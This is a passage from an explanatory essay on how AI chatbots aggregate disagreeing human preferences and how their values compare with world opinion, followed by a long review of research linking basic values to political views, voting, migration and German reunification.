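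A German government commission's 2017 rules for automated driving had already prohibited one likely result, which was choosing victims by personal features such as age. The website's designers also limited what people could vote on by showing characters' ages and social status but not their race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race and ethnicity is an ethical choice. Most people would probably support that choice, but it rules out some preferences before anyone votes.

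### How chatbot training combines raters who disagree

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's choices between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly.

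The usual formula for turning scores into predictions is

*chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b = e<sup>u(a)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>),*

where *u* is a reply's score. If two replies score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the first 73 percent of the time. It assumes that all raters share one set of preferences and sometimes make mistakes. If 27 percent of raters firmly prefer the second reply because of their religion, the reward model can't distinguish them from people who clicked the wrong button.

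Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this training amounts to a Borda count. The reward model ranks replies by the average share of raters who prefer each one to another reply. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a user who is mourning a parent. Sixty of them rank the secular reply first, then the one that mixes practical advice with a prayer, then the purely religious one. The other 40 rank the mixed reply first, then the religious one, then the secular one.

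| Reply | Preferred to secular | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to religious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | | 100% | **70%** |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The secular reply is the majority's first choice and beats each of the others head to head, but the mixed reply gets the highest score. This result is defensible because every rater ranks the mixed reply first or second. But the Borda count's usual weaknesses remain. If the developer leaves out the religious reply, which nobody ranks first, the secular reply wins by 60 to 40. The secular raters could also make their reply win by falsely ranking the mixed reply last, which would lower its average to 40 percent.

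Like other rules based on rankings alone, the method doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so it learns to leave the grants out. If 80 users each lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20 each gain 10, including the information produces a total gain of 200 points and a total loss of 80, but it loses by 80 votes to 20. The researchers proved that no method that learns only from people's choices between replies can always identify the reply with the highest total benefit.

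Their proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally likely to appear, so actual training only approximates a Borda count. The problem disappears if raters differ only through random errors that are similar for all replies. For other cases, the researchers suggest having the reward model learn a range of scores for each reply, so that disagreement stays visible. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 percent of cases designed to provoke one. A model that penalised disagreement did so in 13 percent, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies. But the penalty favours replies that few people object to, and somebody has to decide how large to make it.

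### How chatbots compare with world opinion

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. Pourdavood asked each question five times and compared the answers with the averages of 90 countries. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, the model's answers fell outside the range of the country averages.

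| Question | Scale | Claude | Range of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is sex before marriage justifiable? | 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.12 to 8.83 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |

Claude's answers were most similar to those of northern European and English-speaking countries, though the United States ranked only fourteenth. An average of the world's opinions would have been very different, with answers nearer the middle on questions that divide countries.

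Claude's answers fall outside the range of all countries, but that range is made up of national averages, and many individual Danes and Swedes would fall outside it too. The result is therefore less extreme than it sounds. A country can hardly average 9.02 out of 10 unless a great many of its people answer 10. Claude's answers resemble those of one kind of person, and no country consists only of such people. Pourdavood also chose questions on which countries differ most, so the result doesn't apply to values in general.

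He then rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Another copy of Claude rated the position behind each piece of advice. Naming a country changed that position in only a quarter of cases. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant for any country. When the position did change, it moved towards the country's actual values 60 percent of the time. Only 3.5 percent of all replies left the matter to the user's own culture. One sentence is a weak hint, though, and a user who described their family and community might get different advice.

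In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found a larger effect in newer models. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage and duties to parents. All three gave less individualist advice when the user named a country, though each model gave only ten replies without a country for comparison. Two other AI models scored how individualist the advice was. They may have scored advice as less individualist because it mentioned the family respectfully, even when the recommendation stayed the same, which would explain why the two studies differ.

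Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was more individualist than the survey answers of people in the same countries, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. This figure deserves little weight, because advice about an arranged marriage and an opinion about divorce don't share a scale, and a gap of zero wouldn't mean that they agree. He also seems to have used the wrong survey questions in places. For example, he lists question 45 as the one about divorce, but in that wave of the survey it is about respect for authority.

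The best evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which gave people and models the same prompts. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. People chose between a balanced reply and replies that leaned towards opposite ends of one of Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. In all five countries, their choices centred on the balanced reply, with many people choosing replies on either side of it.

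The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies in English. Nearly all the replies fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people had preferences at least as far in that direction as the models' lowest scores on the two axes. So the models weren't close to the average of these five populations, and they didn't reflect the variety within them. Models released since then may behave differently.

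### Why the models lean the same way

The training text is one likely cause. Much of it is in English, and different companies train their models on similar text, which would explain why all 21 models lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker lean in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

Raters could in principle correct this lean, but they can choose only between replies that a model has written. When researchers sampled four replies to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional one. Raters who wanted a traditional reply could not choose one from the other sets. The number of raters may also be small. In an early public dataset from Anthropic, 115 people supplied all 169,352 comparisons.

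Company policy may explain why some answers are extreme and not merely Western. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, a set of principles for judging replies. Pourdavood points out that a principle such as choosing the *least* discriminatory reply gives no reason to stop short of the end of the scale. This is plausible, but he can't separate the constitution's effect from other causes. When he repeated the survey questions without their introductory instructions, Claude refused to answer more often but otherwise gave nearly the same answers. That test didn't remove the effects of training. A smaller Claude model had almost the same profile, but it came from the same company.

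In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a different company's model, GPT-5.4, gave advice as individualist as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which is evidence against the constitution being the main cause. The weaknesses of his survey benchmark don't affect this result, since he used the same benchmark for both models. Testing one model before and after each stage of its training would be more informative.

A company may have good reasons not to aim for the world average. Claude's answer is less accepting of parents who beat their children than the average answer in any country, and few people would want a chatbot to move closer to the average on that question. But a company that departs from the average has to defend its choice on the merits, and can't claim that the result simply represents human values.

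### Keeping the variety

Some researchers want models to preserve disagreement instead of settling it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Takes on a particular perspective when asked | Which perspectives to allow |
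| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Which population to copy |

The first is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable, which differs between societies. The view that homosexuality is wrong is within the window in Pakistan, but near its edge or outside it in Sweden. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several views, where an earlier system needed a separate model for each community. This takes less computing power, but someone still has to decide which views fall within the window.

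*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that steerable models can adapt to a culture or to a single user. Adapting to the user is usually safer because people within a country differ so much. A chatbot that assumed every Egyptian held the average Egyptian's view would often be wrong about the person asking. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) avoids this problem by describing simulated people by their positions on Inglehart and Welzel's axes.

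A distributional model suits such simulations better than it suits advice. If 70 percent of a population thinks that an unhappy wife should stay in her marriage, and unhappy wives ask the model what to do, it would tell a random 70 percent of them to stay and the other 30 percent to leave. Claude Sonnet 4 was far from this kind of pluralism, since it gave the same answer all five times to 40 of Pourdavood's 47 questions.

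All three forms require data on how people differ. To collect it, Zhang and colleagues found that it helps to ask a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". With this instruction, the share of sets of four that included a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent. Models trained on such sets learned to follow chosen values, while those trained on ordinary sets barely changed, even when the replies came from 21 different models.

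The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so developers can see where people disagree and try different voting rules. Developers still have to choose a rule, and Arrow's theorem means that no rule for combining rankings will have every property they might want. The choice of countries also matters, because none is in sub-Saharan Africa, where teachers' and students' rankings of the basic values differed most from those in the rest of the world.

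*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset in which people from four cultures rank the values behind different answers. Its designers kept a question only if people could reasonably rank the relevant values in more than one way and the answers differed substantially between cultures. They checked the second condition by comparing each culture with others from six groups, such as "East Asian Collectivism" and "American Individualism". These conditions make the dataset good for studying cultural differences but exclude the many questions on which cultures agree. The list of groups also reflects a particular view of what the main cultures are.

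### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging people's values. They argue that values suit particular situations, so an average loses information about which value to use where. They also argue that people's values improve with experience, so an average gives the middle of what people have learned instead of the best.

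They tried an alternative with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The others are about a boy who won't do his homework and the weapons used in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

1. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves. It then summarised their value as a short list of things to attend to, for example ways to help the girl find people with more life experience.
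2. An AI model wrote stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants judged whether the person had become wiser.
3. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows is the moral graph.
4. To find the best values for a situation, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Under this method, an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to.

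The participants seem to have liked the process. When the researchers showed them where their value had ended up, 89 percent thought its position was fair. The method also gave more influence to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Women who had considered an abortion named one value most often, and it rose towards the top under PageRank but fell slightly when the researchers counted votes.

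The moral graph still pools judgements, because majorities decide where the arrows go and PageRank determines how much each one counts. It resembles a small, practical version of extrapolated volition in which participants judge which values are wiser, instead of an AI predicting what they would come to want. But an AI wrote the stories they judged, and a persuasive story could make almost any change look like progress.

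Participants may also have agreed largely because of the questions they were asked. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can agree that a chatbot should listen to a frightened girl and help her think. That agreement is useful for designing a chatbot, but it doesn't resolve their dispute about the law. All the participants were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know whether the method would work as well in Nigeria or China.

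They left out conflicts that no third value could resolve, which they say arose about 4 percent of the time. The arrows formed only one small circle, in which each value counted as wiser than the one before. The researchers expect more circles on questions where one side can gain only if the other loses. For those cases, they suggest giving people separate models or taking a vote.

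## Do political opponents hold different basic values?

Political opponents hold different basic values on average, but the differences are modest, and most people could find opponents whose priorities are much like their own. Values predict views on tradition and order better than views on the economy. They also predict votes better among university graduates than among non-graduates, and better in Western Europe than in post-communist countries.

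### Basic values and political views

*Basic personal values underlie and give coherence to political values* (Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues, 2014) surveyed about 8,500 adults in 15 countries. Respondents compared themselves with 40 of Schwartz's portraits and then said how far they agreed with 18 political statements, such as "Police should have more powers to protect citizens." The statements cover eight topics, including law and order, equality, free enterprise and immigration. The researchers call the answers "political values" but accept that "political attitudes" would also fit.

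The researchers used Schwartz's circle of values to predict which values would go with which political views. For example, they expected people who want a stronger police force to care a lot about security and the neighbouring values of conformity and tradition, and less about self-direction and stimulation, which are on the opposite side of the circle. In the 12 countries without a communist past, all 55 predicted links appeared, and 49 of the correlations were stronger than 0.10.

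In the same 12 countries, all ten values together explained between 17 and 39 percent of the variation in people's political views, from 17 percent for support for military intervention to 39 percent for traditional morality. Age, sex, education and income together explained only 3 to 10 percent.

The highest figures probably overstate the influence of values. One of the statements about traditional morality is that it is extremely important to protect "our traditional religious and moral values". People who see themselves in a portrait of someone devout will naturally agree, so the correlation of 0.45 between tradition and traditional morality comes partly from asking nearly the same question twice. Another weakness is that only the German sample represented a whole country. In most countries, students recruited the respondents, who were more educated, richer and more urban than the population.

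### When the same value points the other way

Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, the three post-communist countries in the study, show that the political meaning of a value depends on history. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Political view | Basic value | 12 other countries | 3 post-communist countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Universalism | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Equality | Security | −0.14 | 0.13 |
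| Free enterprise | Security | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Traditional morality | Tradition | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Traditional morality | Universalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |

People who care about everyone's welfare favour equality in both groups of countries, but people who care about security lean towards free markets in one group and away from them in the other. Schwartz and colleagues point out that communist governments justified themselves by offering security through equality, and that the market economy then brought upheaval. They also suggest that, because those governments suppressed religion, defending religious tradition became a way to express tolerance. These explanations are plausible, and the researchers predicted the positive correlations in the last column before seeing the data. But three countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

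A larger European study supports the general pattern. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011), in *Basic Personal Values and the Meaning of Left-Right Political Orientations*, used representative samples from 20 countries, surveyed in 2002 and 2003. In the countries they class as liberal or traditional, people who prioritized universalism and benevolence tended to place themselves on the left. In post-communist countries, values explained little about where people placed themselves.

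### From values to votes

Many people hold a mix of views that no party offers, so their votes may reflect their values less well than their opinions do. In *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024) studied 20,464 people who had voted in their last national election. They used political scientists' ratings of the parties rather than asking voters to describe their own politics.

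The experts rated each party's position on economic and cultural questions. The cultural scale runs from parties that favour personal freedom in matters such as abortion and same-sex marriage to parties that favour order and tradition. The ten values explained 8 percent of the variation in the cultural position of the party people chose, 4 percent in its economic position, and 1 percent in how much it campaigned against elites.

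Universalism was the best predictor of how people voted. People who valued it highly tended to vote for parties that were culturally liberal and economically left-wing. It was also the only value that predicted voting for the left once the researchers controlled for the other values, whereas security, power, conformity and tradition all predicted voting for the right. Right-wing voters may therefore have more varied motives.

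These percentages are much lower than those for political views, for several reasons. People vote on many issues at once, and their votes also depend on habit, loyalty and the candidates. All voters for a party receive the same score, however much they disagree. The survey's short questionnaire is also imprecise, and Schwartz and Cieciuch report that it reliably distinguishes only seven of the ten values.

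Among graduates, values explained 13 percent of the variation in the cultural position of the party people voted for and 10 percent in its economic position, compared with 5 and 3 percent among other voters. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that graduates know more about what parties stand for and can match their votes to their values more closely. People might also adjust their values to fit their party. People who valued security, conformity or tradition were more likely to vote for culturally conservative parties mainly when the parties strongly emphasized cultural issues.

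### How much do opponents overlap?

Across 11 of the countries that Schwartz and colleagues studied, universalism correlated at 0.30 with accepting immigrants, which means it explained 9 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). To see what this means for political opponents, we can assume that both scores follow a bell curve and split people at the midpoint into a half that is more accepting of immigrants and a half that is less accepting.

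The average universalism score is about half a standard deviation higher in the more accepting half. If we draw the scores of each camp as a curve, the proportion of the area that the two curves share is

*overlap = 1 − (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(r),*

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of 0.30, the overlap is 81 percent. We could therefore pair 81 of every 100 people in one camp with someone in the other camp who cares just as much about universalism. If all we know about someone is that their universalism score is above average, and we guess that they are in the more accepting half, we will be right 60 percent of the time.

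The formula also works for whole value profiles if *r* is the square root of the variation that all ten values explain together. The table applies it to the results above. The figures for votes are rougher, because parties' positions don't follow a bell curve.

| What predicts what | Variation explained | Overlap between camps | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism, accepting immigrants | 9% | 81% | 60% |
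| Ten values, accepting immigrants | 19% | 71% | 64% |
| Ten values, traditional morality | 39% | 57% | 71% |
| Ten values, party's cultural position | 8% | 82% | 59% |
| Ten values, party's economic position | 4% | 87% | 56% |

Dividing people at the midpoint puts many moderates in each camp, so opponents look more alike than committed activists would. Comparing only the most accepting quarter with the least accepting quarter reduces the overlap in universalism from 81 to about 69 percent. Random error in the answers also hides some of the difference. If only 70 percent of the variation in each score were genuine, the true correlation would be 0.43 and the overlap between the two halves would be 72 percent. With either correction, most people in each camp still have a counterpart in the other who cares as much about universalism as they do.

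### Moral foundations on the left and right

Moral foundations theory is the best-known account of how the left and right differ in their values. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek asked volunteers on a research website what they consider when deciding whether something is right or wrong. Liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. According to the theory, a conservative who objects to flag burning is responding to a moral concern that many liberals hardly feel.

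People who volunteer for online studies of morality may be unusually interested in politics. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples, totaling about 34,000 people, and compared them with some 193,000 visitors to the website of moral foundations theory. They confirmed the basic differences between liberals and conservatives, but the links between moral foundations and politics were stronger among the website's visitors than in the other samples. The links also differed between countries, between Black and white respondents, and between social and economic conservatism. Most of the samples came from the United States, as Castilla-Estévez points out in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, so the evidence is weaker for other political cultures.

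The standard questionnaire has the same problem as the statements about traditional morality, because some of its questions are already political. To measure concern for fairness, one item has respondents say whether it is immoral that some children inherit a fortune while poor children inherit nothing. A conservative may disagree because he thinks it fair for parents to pass on what they have earned, but his answer will count as less concern for fairness.

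Other psychologists think that liberals and conservatives share a concern about harm but disagree about what causes it. In the American debate over guns, for example, one side expects people to be harmed if guns are available, and the other expects harm if the government takes them away. If these psychologists are right, some apparent differences in moral concerns are really differences in factual beliefs.

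*Identifying the domains of ideological similarities and differences in attitudes* (2020) uses answers from almost 50,000 Americans about 190 things, from gun control to Britney Spears, to examine where liberals and conservatives disagree most. They differed more on things that other people had rated as related to morality, religion, threat or harm. But once the researchers took into account how political each thing was, none of these features predicted the size of the difference. This makes it harder to explain political divisions by moral concerns alone, but it doesn't refute that explanation, since people may call a topic political because they know that liberals and conservatives disagree about it.

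### Is there one left and one right?

In most countries, people's views don't form two packages, though asking whether the left and the right have different values assumes that they do. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used World Values Survey data on 325,802 people in 99 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. It compared three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's right to jobs) with two economic ones (on welfare and on private ownership of business).

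Within countries, people with more conservative views on culture were on average slightly less favourable to free markets, the opposite of the usual pairing. The average correlation was between −0.01 and −0.06 for all six combinations. Depending on the combination, the correlation was significantly negative in 34 to 58 percent of countries and significantly positive in only 7 to 21 percent.

Malka and colleagues suggest that many people want protection on both cultural and economic issues, or freedom on both. Someone who puts security first may want strict moral rules and a generous state pension, and someone who cares less about security may want neither. This pattern was more common than the left-right one in post-communist, poorer and socially traditional countries, and among people with little interest in politics. People who follow politics closely more often hear which views are supposed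 to go together.

The negative correlations are tiny, though. With about 3,300 respondents in an average country, a correlation of 0.035 is statistically significant despite explaining only about 0.1 percent of the variation. The study also used only one question for each of several attitudes, which weakens correlations. It is therefore better evidence that cultural and economic views are largely separate than that most people fall into protection and freedom camps. In either case, two people who disagree about taxes will often agree about abortion, and the same values may contribute to both the disagreement and the agreement.

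### Which differences in values divide people most?

Small differences in values could still cause a lot of hostility if people see them as matters of right and wrong. Jung and Clifford (2024) tested this in *Varieties of Values* with a representative sample of 863 Americans. They studied 21 values: Schwartz's ten, the five moral foundations and six political values, such as limited government.

Each participant read statements about six of these values. They said whether they agreed with each statement and rated, from 1 to 5, how closely their answer was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. Among people who endorsed a value, care scored highest at 4.25, followed by fairness at 4.18. Power scored lowest at 2.92, close to stimulation and achievement. Jung and Clifford had expected this because they think people moralise the values that help them cooperate, and are less concerned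 with whether a neighbour seeks excitement.

Participants then read about six imaginary people, with details such as age, job, religion, hobby and party. Each description also said whether the person agreed with one of the statements the participant had already judged. The researchers assigned agreement or disagreement at random. Participants rated how much they liked each person, how happy they would be to have them as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would be letting them look after their house.

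Disagreement about a value lowered the average rating by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the person a member of the opposing party instead of the participant's own lowered it by 0.09. Disagreement reduced participants' willingness to trust the person with their house by 0.03 when they didn't see the value as moral at all, and by 0.13 when they saw it as strongly moral. Across the 21 values, the correlation between how moral people considered a value and the effect of disagreeing about it was −0.82.

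This is good evidence that people react badly to others who reject their moral values, but weaker evidence that such values explain hostility between parties. Disagreement had the largest effects for benevolence, universalism, care and fairness, which few people on either side openly reject. The experiment made such disagreement as common as agreement, but someone who says he doesn't care about other people's suffering would alarm most liberals and most conservatives. The two groups also largely agreed about which values are moral (their ratings correlated at 0.77). Real opponents may be more hostile because each side wrongly believes that the other has rejected a value they share.

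### Religious and secular voters

Religion is one of the clearer dividing lines within countries. Piurko and colleagues found that religious Europeans tend to place themselves further to the right than non-religious ones. In a 1998 Israeli study described by Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, Marina Barnea and Schwartz used expert ratings of the parties and found that voters for liberal and secular parties gave more importance to self-direction and less to tradition and conformity. Voters' values were unrelated to the parties' positions on the economy.

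The results from the 12 countries without a communist past fit this pattern. Tradition, the basic value closest to religion, correlated at 0.45 with traditional morality but only at 0.17 with free enterprise. Religious and secular voters are therefore likely to disagree more about abortion than about taxes.

The connection between religion and party also depends on which other divisions matter in a country. In the United States, for example, Black Protestants are among the most religious groups but vote overwhelmingly for the Democrats, the more secular of the two main parties. Their history with the parties and their views on racial equality influence their vote more than shared religious values do. Devoutness helps predict someone's view of same-sex marriage but may not predict their vote.

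### Civilisations, democracy and sex

In a 1993 essay and in *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996), the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations, cultural groups of countries that he distinguished largely by religion. He thought Western ideas such as democracy and individual rights had little appeal in many other civilisations, including the Islamic one.

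Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart tested Huntington's claim about values in *The True Clash of Civilizations* (2003), using World Values Survey data from 1995 to 2001. People in Muslim and Western countries had similarly favourable attitudes to democracy. They differed over whether religious leaders should have political influence, but the West also differed from many non-Muslim countries on this. The largest gap between the West and Muslim countries was over gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Huntington was therefore right that religious traditions have a lasting effect on values, but he seems to have been wrong about what the main difference is.

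Norris and Inglehart also expected the gap over sex and gender to grow, because younger generations in the West were becoming more liberal. Later surveys support this prediction, since homosexuality is among the topics on which countries' views have moved furthest apart.

Newer research suggests that people agree less about democracy than they appear to. In *Democracy Misunderstood* (2019), Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel found that many people who say they support democracy understand it in authoritarian terms, for example as citizens obeying their rulers. This was most common where few people held liberal values. Norris and Inglehart's comparison may therefore hide disagreement about how countries should be governed, just as people who all favour equality may want different things.

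None of these surveys tests Huntington's prediction about conflict. Countries can disagree deeply about divorce without becoming enemies, and the evidence on whether cultural differences lead to civil war is mixed.

People also disagree about sex and gender within countries, as well as between them. Malka and colleagues note that in relatively liberal countries, average views on sexual morality tend to fall near the middle of the scale, and many people remain traditional. An evangelical Christian in Texas may agree with a Muslim in Cairo about homosexuality and disagree with secular neighbors.

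## Do values shape political positions, or do positions shape values?

Values and political positions shape each other, and which influence is stronger depends on what we compare. Broad views about equality and the role of government often last longer than party loyalty, while opinions on a particular policy can change when a party leader takes a new position. Most studies of the question measure general political principles, so they are weaker evidence about the basic values on Schwartz's circle.

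### Why a correlation can't show what came first

People who value tradition tend to oppose same-sex marriage. Their attachment to tradition may have led them to oppose it. Or they may have joined a conservative party because of its tax policy and learned there to think of themselves as traditional. Or religious parents may have taught them both to value tradition and to oppose same-sex marriage. A single survey would show the same correlation in all three cases.

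Researchers can learn more by interviewing the same people repeatedly, which is called a panel study. They usually fit two equations at once:

*party now = a × party before + b × values before*

*values now = c × values before + d × party before.*

*a* measures how stable party loyalty is, and *c* measures how stable values are. If *b* is large, people with right-wing values later moved to the right more often than others who started with the same party. If *b* is large and *d* is close to zero, values seem to come first.

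Random measurement error can make this method give the wrong answer. Suppose values and party loyalty correlate at 0.5, and nobody changes either between two surveys. The surveys record party loyalty perfectly, but only 60 percent of the variance in the values scores reflects real differences in values. With all scores standardised, the equations then give 0 for *b* and 0.18 for *d*, as if party loyalty had shaped people's values. This is because the earlier score measures a person's values imperfectly, and knowing their party improves the estimate. Whichever of the two a survey measures better will tend to look like the cause, unless researchers estimate the error and correct for it.

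People can also mistake differences between individuals for changes within them. PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs* describes a study of more than 17,000 New Zealanders who answered at least three surveys. Conservatives were on average less open to new experiences than liberals, but a change in someone's openness didn't predict a change in their politics.

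Another kind of evidence comes from people who move to a new country or whose government is replaced, because their circumstances change while their upbringing stays the same. If their political views still match those of the society they grew up in, present circumstances can't fully explain them.

### Immigrants and the views of their birth countries

Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, studied 6,249 people who had moved from one of 32 mostly European countries to another. The immigrants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. Luttmer and Singhal compared immigrants living in the same country and controlled for income, education, religion, work history and many other factors.

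An immigrant's support for redistribution was 0.34 points higher for each additional point of average support in their birth country. Average support differed by about a point and a half between the least favourable countries, such as Denmark, and the most favourable, such as Greece. We would therefore expect a Greek living in Germany to be about half a point more favourable than a similar Dane living there.

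By this measure, the birth country mattered about as much as household income, but neither predicts an individual's view well. Personal characteristics and the country of residence explained 10.0 percent of the variation in immigrants' answers, and adding the birth country's average opinion and national income raised this only to 10.6 percent.

The effect weakened with time but didn't disappear. It was 0.48 for immigrants who had lived in their new country for up to 20 years, 0.26 for those who had been there longer, and 0.23 for people born there to at least one immigrant parent. Immigrants from countries that favour redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that favour it, so the pattern isn't just a habit of answering surveys in a certain way.

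People choose to migrate, which could distort the comparison. If migrants picked countries that suited their politics, the effect would look smaller than it is. More seriously, migrants from some countries may stand to gain more from redistribution in ways the survey missed. When Luttmer and Singhal raised the number of control variables from 96 to 459, the effect fell only to 0.29, but they accept that they can't completely rule out this second possibility.

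The study also leaves open whether the immigrants brought different basic values or different factual beliefs. Support for redistribution is an attitude, not a basic value. A Greek immigrant might support it because they care more about equality than a Dane does, or because they believe that people get rich through luck and connections. Luttmer and Singhal count both values and beliefs as culture if they come from upbringing and last. They show that background affects political positions, but not that it does so through basic values.

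### East and West Germans

When Germany was divided after 1945, its institutions changed but most people stayed where they were. The division depended on agreements between the Allies, not on residents' views of the welfare state. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared the two populations after reunification. East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for how much each person stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. East Germans were becoming more like West Germans, and the economists calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

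The gap may take longer to close. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023) found that it still existed 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents pass these views on to their children.

Comparing East and West Germans does not cleanly isolate the effect of communism. In 2020 the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out that the two regions already differed before the war, including in the size of the working class and in church attendance. About three million people also left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism were presumably more likely to go. Luttmer and Singhal add that nobody can tell which part of East German life made the difference. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*,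 a summary of the original study, mentions two possible causes, the teaching of communism in schools and getting used to a large state.

The German case supports both sides of the argument over whether values shape political positions or positions shape values. An East German who was fifty in 1990 had views about the state before choosing between the parties of reunified Germany, but a political regime had helped to produce those views.

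### Do voters change their party or their values?

The best-known evidence that party comes first is Paul Goren's *Party identification and core political values* (2005), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Goren compared party loyalty with four principles: equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. In models that corrected for random error in the answers, party loyalty was more stable than any of the four principles. It also predicted later changes in all of them except family values, while none of them predicted changes in party loyalty.

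*Core political values and the long-term shaping of partisanship* (Evans and Neundorf, 2018) found almost the reverse in England. It followed 7,582 people through up to seven surveys between 1991 and 2007. Six statements, including "There is one law for the rich and one for the poor," measured economic values. A statistical model corrected for random error and sorted people into left-wing (20 percent), centrist (58 percent) and right-wing (22 percent) groups.

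The next table converts their results into the chance that a person supports each party at the next survey, two to four years later.

| Party before | Economic values before | Labour next | Conservative next | Neither next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Left-wing | 94% | under 1% | 5% |
| Labour | Right-wing | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Conservative | Left-wing | 5% | 68% | 26% |
| Conservative | Right-wing | under 1% | 93% | 6% |
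| Neither | Left-wing | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Neither | Right-wing | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Most people kept their party whatever their values. But Labour supporters with right-wing values left the party three times as often as those with left-wing values, and Conservatives with left-wing values left more than four times as often as those with right-wing values. Party support hardly influenced values. People with centrist values rarely moved to the left or the right, whichever party they had supported.

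The pattern held for young and old, rich and poor, and people with and without much education. Economic values were about as stable among people aged 15 to 24 as among older people, while party loyalty became firmer with age, which fits the idea that values form first. Values had a much stronger effect on party loyalty before 1997, when Labour and the Conservatives were further apart. After that, the effect of left-wing values on support for Labour fell to about a third of what it had been, since voters who care about equality have less reason to switch when the parties offer similar policies.

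One weakness is that the three groups are very broad. Someone could become noticeably friendlier to private business and still count as a centrist. At least 97 percent of centrists were still centrists at the next survey, so there was almost no change for party loyalty to explain. The six statements also aren't basic values in Schwartz's sense. For example, "Private enterprise is the best way to solve Britain's economic problems" is partly a factual belief.

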